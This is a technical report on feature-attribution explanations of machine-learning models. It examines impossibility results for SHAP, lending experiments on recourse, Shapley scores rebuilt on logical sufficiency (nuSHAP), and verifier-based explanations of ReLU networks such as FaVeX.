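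The plain gradient, the slope of f at x, avoids this problem for a different reason. It isn't complete, so behaviour far from x can't affect it. If the slope with respect to feature j is positive, a sufficiently small increase in that feature will raise the output, but the slope alone doesn't determine how small. If the slope is 0.3 and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, f keeps rising for at least 3 units. Without a limit on how fast the slope can change, f could start falling almost immediately.

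Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a similar conclusion. In their framework, a gradient gives no usable information about a function known only to be differentiable, even if there is a limit on how steep the function can be. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

Sharp corners aren't necessary for the impossibility result. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a version for simple polynomial models, and two curves are enough to show why. Let the baseline be spread evenly between −3 and 3, so that the average of t is 0 and the average of t² is 3. At t = 1:

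| Model | Output at 1 | Baseline average | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| f(t) = −t²/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 1 | −1 |

A quadratic has one coefficient more than a straight line, and this is enough to set the slope and the score independently.

### Whether trained models behave this badly

One objection is that the theorem concerns a test's worst-case performance, while a bank's network is trained on data rather than constructed to make SHAP fail. If training tends to produce models whose output rises steadily with savings, a positive SHAP score for someone with above-average savings may be good evidence that saving more would raise the output.

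If a user considers both models in one of the proof's pairs equally likely, any test based on the scores is right half the time on average. To do better, the user needs a reason to expect one kind of model over the other. The user may well have one, but it comes from knowledge about the model, not from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on eight real datasets. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed both methods' scores, and compared them with how the networks responded. For recourse, for example, they used data on wine quality and asked whether the output was rising or falling. For spurious features, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and asked whether the output was flat or varying. Measured by sensitivity and specificity, the scores predicted the networks' responses about as well as random guessing.

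The tests' accuracy has to be compared with what guessing would achieve on the same data. If a network's output is rising in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rising" is right 80% of the time without looking at any scores. Some of the tests were right more than half the time because the data were unbalanced in this way, but they still didn't beat guessing. These results suggest that the theorem matters for more than artificial models, although eight datasets can't show how often the scores fail elsewhere.

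Cheon and colleagues provide evidence from lending. They trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for every refused applicant. They call a feature responsive if the applicant could get approved by changing only that feature, within realistic limits. The table shows percentages of refused applicants for boosted trees. The last column excludes features that nobody can change, such as age.

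| Dataset | Has a responsive feature | LIME lists one | SHAP lists one | SHAP lists one, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 25.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| german | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
| givemecredit | 76.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

The raw failure rates exaggerate the problem with the scores. On heloc, 82.3% of SHAP's lists contained no responsive feature, but 53.1% of refused applicants had no way to get approved and another 21.6% had to change several features together, so no list could have included a responsive feature for them. Among the remaining applicants, SHAP listed at least one responsive feature for about 70%. On german, it did so for about 1% of the corresponding group, rising to 48% when SHAP was restricted to changeable features.

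Many of these failures have simpler causes than the one the theorem describes. The lists also did badly for logistic regression, where increasing a given feature always pushes the output in the same direction. On heloc, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no responsive feature for that model. Some features can't change, and others push the output toward approval but not past the threshold.

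Other failures do involve direction, even in a model that nobody designed to deceive. In one experiment, Cheon and colleagues kept the numerical features of givemecredit instead of dividing them into ranges. SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations. Changing income alone could lead to approval in 20.6% of those cases, but in 10.7% only a lower income would work. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME included a feature for which any sufficiently large change in the expected direction would lead to approval.

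### Ruling out complicated models

If training alone doesn't make the scores reliable, the framework of Günther and colleagues addresses what else a user would need to know about the model. The user starts with a class of possible models and learns the prediction at x. An explanation is **uninformative** if, for almost any finite set of other inputs, it doesn't narrow down the possible outputs there any further than the prediction did. This definition covers every conclusion about other inputs, not just those about slopes.

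Exact SHAP scores are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The interventional score at x depends only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can put tiny leaves around any finite set of points that share no feature value with x and assign them any outputs without changing the scores. The result also holds for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model, but a score gives a term's value at only one point, and without a limit on depth the term can be completely different nearby.

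SHAP becomes informative if the user knows the tree's maximum depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, which limits how many other points it can fit while keeping the same SHAP scores. But an informative explanation may rule out very little, and Günther and colleagues present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Anchors follow the same pattern unless their precision is exactly 1, in which case they are informative however deep the tree is. A rule with 95% precision is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the 5% of exceptions could include any finite set of points. Solver-checked rules allow no exceptions, so they are also informative at any depth.

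Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP explanations remain uninformative for unlimited trees even after collecting any finite number of them at randomly chosen points. This is still a worst-case result, because a model counts as possible until something rules it out with certainty. The result leaves open what many explanations could establish with high probability, which is probably closer to how analysts use them.

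Another way to avoid the impossibility theorem is to give up completeness or linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives up both in a method for finding which parts of a language model matter for its output. The method learns scores by using them to choose which parts stay active. Only comparisons between scores affect this choice, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it, and the sum of the scores is arbitrary. With just one part, there is nothing to compare, and the score stays at zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but this doesn't prove that the scores predict how the model responds to a change.

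*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features, not how the output responds when a feature changes. In its simulations, the order of two features with equal effects flipped close to half the time under both versions of SHAP tested.

### Querying the model

The scores don't show how the output responds when a feature changes, but someone who can run the model can often find out easily by changing the feature and looking at the output. If f is known either to rise or to fall throughout the neighbourhood, comparing f(x) with the output at one slightly higher value of the feature shows which it does.

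Finding out whether f varies at all takes more queries. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of feature j, and somewhere within δ of xⱼ it differs from f(x) by at least ε. Because of the limit L, it must differ from f(x) over a stretch at least ε/L long, out of a neighbourhood 2δ wide. A randomly chosen value therefore lands on that stretch with probability at least ε/(2Lδ). If we report variation whenever a query gives a different output, then after n queries:

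specificity = 1 and sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/(2Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.1, L = 0.5 and δ = 1, each query has at least a 10% chance of finding the variation, and 29 queries are enough for a sensitivity of 95%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form. (Their poster has 2ε/(Lδ) instead of ε/(2Lδ), but with ε defined as above, that can exceed 1, so it can't be a probability.) The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how many other features the model has, and estimating SHAP scores usually takes many model evaluations anyway.

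Cheon and colleagues explain predictions by querying the model directly. Their responsiveness score is the share of allowed changes to one feature that lead to approval. In one of their examples, the model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or zero leads to approval, but reducing it to one doesn't, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. Unlike an attribution score, a responsiveness score has a direct meaning for the applicant, though it doesn't show which changes work.

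For features with too many values to list, Cheon and colleagues test 500 random changes. If none succeeds, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the allowed changes would. Smaller samples can miss narrow ranges of successful changes. One refused applicant who was using 99% of their available credit could get approval by reducing this to below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to 55%. Twenty values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 99% would miss the narrower range about 59% of the time, while 500 would almost certainly find it.

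The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. The heloc data has 31 features that applicants can change. Trying 30 values of each takes 930 queries if one feature changes at a time, 418,500 if two change together and about 121 million if three do.

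## Shapley values rebuilt on logical sufficiency

Cheon and colleagues replaced attribution scores with direct queries to the model. Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé prefer a smaller repair. They blame the misleading scores on the value function, which averages the classifier's output, and keep the Shapley formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues replace the average with a yes-or-no test:

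worth of S = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is still the average change in worth from fixing that feature, when we fix the features one at a time in random order. But the worth now changes only once in each order, from 0 to 1, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features to it. The score is therefore the probability that fixing this feature is the step that guarantees the prediction. No score is negative, and the scores add up to 1 unless the classifier gives every input the same class.

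Marques-Silva (2026) names voting games as the inspiration for the new game in *Trustable Explainable AI*, a talk at that year's SAT conference. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used voting games to measure a committee member's power by how often that member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

### What the new game has to satisfy

Létoffé and colleagues require a feature to score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The new scores meet this requirement. If feature i has a positive score, adding it to some insufficient set S makes the set sufficient. The enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set, which must include i, because otherwise S would already have been sufficient. So i is relevant. Conversely, if i belongs to a minimal sufficient set, removing it makes the set insufficient, and adding it back makes the set sufficient again. That addition contributes to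 i's score, and no other step can subtract from it, so the score is positive.

They also require that the scores not depend on how the classes are numbered, and that the method work when the classes are not numbers. Both follow from the sufficiency test, which checks only whether an input gets the same class as the instance. Merging some of the other classes doesn't change the scores either. In the honours-student example, changing two predictions for other students raised the SHAP score of honours status from 0 to 10/36. Its score under the new method is 1 before and after the change.

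Létoffé and colleagues also tried a compromise that averages a value of 1 for each input that gets the instance's class and 0 for every other input. This is what Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 definition gives when the chosen class is the predicted one. It removes the dependence on the numbers used to label the classes and needs only a small change to the SHAP tool. On six small decision trees with more than two classes, the ordinary tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the modified tool never did. But with two classes, the compromise changes at most the signs of the scores, so all the yes/no counterexamples still apply.

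Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores stay the same if we instead give a set of features a worth of 1 when changing only those features can change the class. In an order where feature i completes a sufficient set, changing i and the features after it can change the class, but changing only the features after it cannot. In the reversed order, those later features come before i, so i completes a set that can change the class. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so i is equally likely to complete either kind of set, and its two scores are equal.

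### The four-feature function again

The function from the start of this report has the minimal sufficient sets {1, 2} and {2, 4} at (0, 0, 1, 1). Feature 3 never completes a sufficient set, so we can ignore it and list the six orders of the others:

| Order of fixing | Feature that guarantees the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 2 |
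| 4, 2, 1 | 2 |

Feature 2 scores 4/6, and features 1 and 4 score 1/6 each. The same method works for the other examples. The last row of the next table is a decision tree from *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé chose the tree's outputs so that both relevant features would have a SHAP score of zero.

| Example | Minimal sufficient sets | SHAP scores | New scores |
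|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature function | {1, 2}, {2, 4} | −0.125, −0.333, 0.083, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 0, 1/6 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0.125, 0.375, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Gate | {1, 2, 3} | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Honours student | {1} | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Four-feature tree | {1, 2} | 0, 0, −0.042, −0.208 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |

The new scores depend only on the minimal sufficient sets. They have no sign, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. They also don't reflect how close a set comes to being sufficient. Suppose a classifier has 20 yes/no features and outputs x₁, and the instance consists of 20 ones. Feature 1 scores 1. Now change the class of the one input that differs from the instance only in feature 20. Fixing feature 1 still preserves the prediction for all but one of 524,288 inputs, but it is no longer sufficient.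 The only minimal sufficient set is now {1, 20}, and each of the two features scores 1/2. Their exact SHAP scores are about 0.50 and 0.05. Someone who cares about any possible change to this prediction may accept the tie, because changing feature 20 alone changes the class, but someone who wants to know what mostly drives the classifier would not.

For regression models, the scores also depend on the tolerance δ. In the first regression example from an earlier section, where fixing x₁ at 1 determines the output, the new scores are 1 and 0 for any δ below 1. At δ = 1 they become 1/2 each, and from δ = 3.5 upwards both are 0.

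### Other ways to combine minimal sufficient sets

Other researchers had already built scores from minimal sufficient sets without using Shapley values. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) proposed scoring a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. Biradar and colleagues (2024) adapted several measures of voting power, including the Deegan–Packel index, which gives every minimal sufficient set equal credit and divides it equally among the set's members. The Banzhaf index, another voting measure, is the fraction of all sets of other features that become sufficient when the feature is added.

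All of these give zero to the irrelevant features and only to them, and none depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. They can still rank the relevant features differently. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, or if x₂ = 1 and at least one of x₃, x₄ and x₅ is 1. When all five features are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Each of features 3, 4 and 5 |
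|---|---|---|---|
| Share of minimal sufficient sets | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Banzhaf | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.063 |
| Shapley, with the new worth | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Feature 1 guarantees the prediction by itself, while feature 2 does so only in combination with other features. The new Shapley scores and the Banzhaf index rank feature 1 first. The other two rules rank feature 2 first because it occurs in more sets, and the simple share gives features 1 and 3 the same score.

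So the three requirements don't select one ranking. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* objects that the rival proposals are not Shapley values and can therefore give unsatisfactory results. This objection relies on the Shapley axioms, and Huang and Marques-Silva had themselves pointed out that nobody has shown these axioms capture what makes a good explanation. The new value function corrects which features get a score of zero, but choosing one ranking of the relevant features over another still needs a separate justification.

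### Estimating the scores

The new scores can be harder to compute than the old ones. For one well-studied class of logical circuits, exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. A feature is relevant exactly when its new score is nonzero, so an efficient algorithm for the scores would also decide relevance, which is already NP-complete for these circuits.

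The team's tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores. It uses an algorithm that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009:

1. Pick an order of the features at random.
2. Fix the features in that order until the fixed set is sufficient.
3. Add one point to the feature that completed the set.
4. Repeat r times, and divide each feature's points by r.

For large enough r, each feature's estimate satisfies:

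Pr( |estimate − exact score| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

The team set the error margin ε to 0.0015 and the allowed probability α of exceeding it to 0.015. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.09 million sampled feature orders are enough, however many features there are. The guarantee covers each feature separately, so with 784 features it allows about 12 estimates outside the margin on average.

An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is exactly zero, however few orders nuSHAP draws. But a relevant feature that rarely completes a sufficient set may also get an estimate of zero, so a zero estimate, unlike an exact score of zero, doesn't prove irrelevance.

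Deciding whether a set is sufficient is the slow step. For decision trees and several other kinds of model, it takes polynomial time, and nuSHAP's method can then estimate scores that are true of the model itself. For models that need a solver, the number of checks becomes a problem. Ignatiev and colleagues' boosted trees for the adult data had 12 features and took 0.17 seconds per check, so testing all 4,096 sets to get exact scores would take about 12 minutes. Their german data had 21 features and took 1.33 seconds per check, so testing all the sets would take a month for a single applicant. A careful program could skip many of these checks, but large models would still take too long.

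### Sufficiency on a sample

The practical version of nuSHAP avoids the model altogether. It takes a table of inputs with their predictions, which might be the training data or inputs that someone has run through the model, and tests sufficiency only on those rows:

for all x in the sample: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

This check is fast because the work grows in proportion to m × n, where m is the number of features and n is the number of rows. For each row whose class differs from the instance's, the program records which features differ. A set of features is sufficient on the sample if it includes at least one of the differing features for each such row.

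Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk at the KR conference in July, works through a sample of seven inputs for the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), which has class 1. Four of the seven have class 0:

| Sampled input with class 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

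Feature 1 differs in every row, so {1} is sufficient on this sample. The only other minimal sufficient set is {2, 4}. The new scores are 2/3 for feature 1, 1/6 each for features 2 and 4, and zero for feature 3.

These scores may not hold once the nine possible inputs outside the sample are included. Suppose the classifier gives class 0 to one of them, (1, 1, 0, 1), and the other eight create no further exceptions. Feature 3 is then necessary, the minimal sufficient sets become {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, and the scores change to 1/4, 1/12, 7/12 and 1/12. Feature 3 now has the highest score, but it scored zero on the sample because this one input was missing.

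*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* acknowledges this limitation, calling sample-based explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". The sufficiency test never rejects a set that is sufficient for the model, but with a small sample it will wrongly accept many others. Drawing more random orders doesn't correct these errors, because it only brings the estimates closer to the scores for that sample.

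### Comparing nuSHAP with the SHAP tool

The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues compares the SHAP tool with nuSHAP on eleven datasets. The team explained 50 randomly chosen predictions for each tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They recorded the inputs that the SHAP tool generated and used them as nuSHAP's sample. The SHAP tool ran in exact mode on the four datasets with at most 14 features and estimated the scores on the rest.

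To compare rankings, they used rank-biased overlap, which looks at the top feature in each list, then the top two, and so on. At their settings, it is:

overlap = Σ for d = 1 to 5 of (1/2ᵈ) × (features shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The next table gives the average overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by signed score and by absolute score. The chance column, which is not in the overview, gives the expected overlap for a random ranking.

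| Dataset (features) | Model | Inputs in sample | Overlap, signed | Overlap, absolute | Chance | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (14) | logistic regression | 68,046 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral (6) | logistic regression | 63.7 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris (4) | decision tree | 955 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 (6) | decision tree | 63.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
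| connect_4 (42) | nearest neighbours | 9,203 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase (57) | nearest neighbours | 13,654 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf (44) | nearest neighbours | 36,460 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 (166) | boosted trees | 3,930 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 (85) | boosted trees | 2,961 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna (180) | boosted trees | 2,757 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
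| MNIST (784) | neural network | 2,930 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

nuSHAP was faster on six datasets and at most 2.2 seconds slower on the others. It started from inputs that the SHAP tool had already generated, however, so the comparison flatters it if its times leave out producing and classifying those inputs.

The overview's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' results fits MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but not iris, mux6 or corral. The average overlap is above chance on all ten tabular datasets, and on spambase it is more than ten times the chance level. Still, the tools often disagree about the most important features. On adult, the overlap was only 0.37 even though the SHAP tool was in exact mode, so errors from sampling sets of features can't explain the difference.

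The two rankings also differ because nuSHAP's scores are never negative. A feature with a large negative SHAP score can therefore be at the top of nuSHAP's list and at the bottom of SHAP's signed list. On dna, ranking by absolute SHAP score raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.43.

### Ceilings and ties

The overlap cannot reach 1 in this experiment, because the measure's five weights add up to 31/32. Even identical rankings score only 0.97, and on iris, which has four features, the maximum is 0.94. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, which reports the same experiment, describes it as surprising that the overlap is never 1. The KR talk adds to the confusion by illustrating the measure with a plain average over the five depths. On that scale, identical rankings score 1, and a list whose top five features are reversed scores 0.42. At the experiment's settings, the reversed list scores 0.12.

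Tied scores cause a more serious problem. nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of exactly zero, so its top five can include several tied features. The measure needs them in some order, and the papers give no rule for breaking the ties. Suppose only one feature is relevant to a prediction, and both tools rank it first. If the next four places in nuSHAP's list go to arbitrary zero-scored features that SHAP ranks lower, the overlap is only 0.69, even though the two lists match on everything nuSHAP is supposed to measure.

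If both lists start with the same two relevant features in the same order and match nowhere else, the overlap is 0.88. With three such features, it is 0.94. Several of the highest overlaps in the experiment have exactly these values: 0.69 on coil2000, 0.88 on dna and 0.94 on spambase. Ties may have caused the shortfall, but real disagreement about the lower places would give the same numbers. Ties can also raise the overlap if both tools give zero to the same features and list them in dataset column order. Comparing only the features with non-zero scores, or averaging over all ways of breaking the ties, would separate these effects.

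On MNIST, the overlap never rose above 0.06, so the tools never chose the same top pixel. But neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, and the measure counts two adjacent pixels as a complete mismatch. With 784 features, the average new score is only about 0.0013, which is smaller than the error margin of 0.0015. The actual errors are probably much smaller than the margin for scores this low, but the guarantee alone doesn't establish the order of the pixels.

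Sample size also complicates the comparison. The corral and mux6 datasets each have 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them, so nuSHAP's scores there should be close to the true sufficiency scores. The overlap was 0.53 on corral and 0.70 on mux6. The lowest overlaps come from datasets with 85 or more features, where a few thousand inputs cover almost none of the feature space. On those datasets, SHAP and nuSHAP could disagree because SHAP's ranking conflicts with the model's sufficient sets, or because nuSHAP's sample misses the inputs that determine those sets. Running both tools on large decision trees, where nuSHAP could check sufficiency on the model itself, would help distinguish these two causes.

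### From agreement to better decisions

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* describes nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, and the SHAP tool's results as misleading in almost all of the tests. "Misleading" here means breaking the zero-score rule, which Létoffé and colleagues designed the new game to obey. The guarantee holds for exact scores, but the practical tool works from a sample. A low overlap between SHAP and nuSHAP shows that SHAP departs from this standard, which some critics reject, but it doesn't show that a doctor or loan officer would make worse decisions with SHAP's ranking. Testing that would require giving people one ranking or the other and measuring how well they predict the model's behaviour, catch its errors or choose what to change.

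Neither July 2026 talk reports such a study or any new comparison. In the KR talk, Marques-Silva repeats the overlap figures from January 2025, calls nuSHAP "still a prototype", and raises the possibility of retracting papers that used SHAP, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them. Retracting them would require evidence about what each paper concluded from its scores. In the SAT talk, Marques-Silva acknowledges that sample-based explanations have drawbacks and suggests that the new scores create more work for automated reasoning tools, since every score depends on many sufficiency checks.

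## Checking explanations of neural networks

A single sufficiency check takes almost no time on a decision tree but may never finish on a neural network, so most research on networks proves a narrower claim.

### What each check costs

To check whether a set S is sufficient on a decision tree, a program searches the leaves with a different class for one whose path is compatible with the values fixed in S. If there is none, S is sufficient. A monotonic classifier, in which raising a feature never lowers the class, needs only two evaluations, one with the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If both give the instance's class, every input in between does too, so S is sufficient. The check is also fast for d-DNNF circuits, in which parts joined by "and" never share a feature and parts joined by "or" are never true together. These properties let a program count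 the inputs with class 1 in a single pass.

Most work on networks concerns ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. Each neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z, so k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns.

| Question | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Is S sufficient? | Fast | Finding a counterexample is NP-complete |
| What is one minimal sufficient set? | Fast | One sufficiency check per feature |
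| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is feature i relevant? | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ at worst |
| What is the exact SHAP score of i? | Fast | #P-hard |

NP-complete here means anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ problems are a step harder because a program has to both search through sets and prove something about all inputs. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

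*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proved both results about the smallest set. Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard, even for trees. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, showed that it is NP-hard to tell trees with a very small sufficient set from trees in which even a mildly good set needs almost every feature. A minimal sufficient set can be found efficiently for a tree, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proved that a minimal probabilistic set, which allows exceptions, cannot be, unless P = NP.

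Relevance is easy to check for decision trees because a feature is relevant if it appears in a minimal changing set, and we can find these sets from the tree's leaves. For each leaf with a different class, we list the features that would have to change for the instance to reach it. The lists that contain no smaller list are exactly the minimal changing sets. For a network, we would have to find a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when we remove feature i.

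These are worst cases, and Marques-Silva notes that solvers often do much better in practice. For example, checks on the boosted trees from 2019 took about a second or less. But he also says that medium-sized and large networks have been a challenge since work on logical explanation began.

### Small changes only

For networks, researchers usually let the free features move only a limited distance ε from the instance. A set S is then sufficient within ε if:

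for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i, then κ(x) = κ(v)

If S is empty, this is the standard definition of local robustness, which says that no small change to the input alters the class. If S is not empty, a counterexample is an adversarial example that leaves the features in S unchanged. Researchers can therefore use existing network verifiers, which are programs built to prove robustness. According to Marques-Silva, finding an explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness once for each feature.

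However, the claim then covers far fewer inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.25, a pixel can get somewhat lighter or darker, but a black pixel can't turn white. For yes/no features coded as 0 and 1, any ε below 1 allows no change. The toad that refuted Anchors' pit viper rule would not count as a counterexample to the restricted claim.

### A network with two inputs

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how much depends on ε:

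h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g = 1 + h₂ − h₁

The class is 1 if g is positive and 0 otherwise. The instance is (0, 0), where g = 1.

If only x₁ changes, h₁ and h₂ stay equal and g stays at 1. If only x₂ changes, g = 1 − x₂. If both can change, g is lowest when both rise by ε, which gives 1 − 2ε.

| ε | Lowest g, both free | Lowest g, feature 1 fixed | Lowest g, feature 2 fixed | Minimal sufficient sets |
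|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | the empty set |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | {1} and {2} |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | {2} |

The set {1} is sufficient at ε = 0.75 but not at ε = 1.5, where (0, 1.5) is a counterexample. At ε = 0.4, no feature has to be fixed, so an explanation of this kind would be empty.

The usual way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm, with a verifier doing each check. A feature stays free only if the verifier proves that the class can't change while that feature and all those freed earlier vary.

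At ε = 0.75, the result depends on the order in which we free the features. If we free feature 1 first, the proof succeeds, but also freeing feature 2 allows the counterexample (0.75, 0.75), so the result is {2}. The reverse order gives {1}.

### Bounds, splits and timeouts

A verifier can't test every point within ε, so it calculates ranges. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. In the example, suppose ε = 0.75 and only feature 1 is free. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −0.75 and 0.75, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.75, and g lies between 0.25 and 1.75. Since g is always positive, one pass through the network proves the class can't change.

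At ε = 1.5, the same calculation puts g between −0.5 and 2.5. g is actually 1 throughout, but this range is too wide to prove anything because the calculation does not account for h₁ and h₂ rising together. Linear bound propagation reduces this error by carrying linear expressions through the network instead of plain ranges.

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem by whether a neuron is on or off. In the example, h₁ and h₂ both equal x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so they cancel. Linear bounds now give exactly 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. This method, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer eventually, but each split can double the number of cases. Meanwhile, the verifier searches for a counterexample by pushing inputs towards another class.

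In practice, users set a time limit, so the verifier may return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. If it returns no answer, the usual procedure keeps the feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features. A large set can therefore mean that the network depends on many features or that the verifier ran out of time.

### Up to 230,000 neurons

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) deals with timeouts by sorting features into three groups: those proved free, those with a counterexample and those left undecided. Undecided features stay free in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

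One example is a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features, with ε = 0.6. The usual procedure frees features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on features 7 and 9, so it returns {6, 7, 9}. The new procedure leaves feature 7 free after the timeout and then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so it returns {6, 7, 8, 9}, with feature 7 marked as undecided.

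De Palma and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they regard the features with counterexamples as clearly decisive. The usual procedure had proved that feature 8 can vary without changing the class as long as features 6, 7 and 9 are fixed, so the counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7. Such a counterexample shows that changing a group of features can change the class, but not that the feature in question belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

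Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by first trying to free many features at once, reusing the splits from earlier queries, and looking for new counterexamples near the points where the last search ended. They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows averages for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The neuron counts for the convolutional networks are for the slightly larger images in the other two datasets.

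| Network | Neurons | ε | Images | Procedure | Pixels listed | With a counterexample | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | usual | 71 | not given | 21 |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | usual | 83 | not given | 48 |
| 3-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 0.25 | 10 | usual | 248 | 0 | 2,690 |
| 3-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 0.25 | 10 | new | 255 | 160 | 613 |
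| 7-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | usual | 452 | 0 | 14,318 |
| 7-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | new | 457 | 207 | 4,447 |

On the small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as the better of two earlier procedures. On the convolutional networks, the usual procedure found no counterexamples. For the largest network, it listed 452 of the 784 pixels without establishing that any of them was needed. The new procedure took about a third of the time and found counterexamples for 207 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the new procedure reduced the time per image for the largest network from more than seven hours to just under two.

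The order in which pixels were freed strongly affected the length of the lists. On traffic signs, with the 20-neuron network, the order from an earlier tool called VeriX gave lists averaging 737 pixels. De Palma and colleagues first free the pixels that, when changed alone, leave the largest provable margin between the predicted class and the closest competing class. This reduced the average to 352 pixels for the same images and the same ε. Both orders give sufficient lists, so the length of a list partly reflects the order, not just how much of the image the network depends on.

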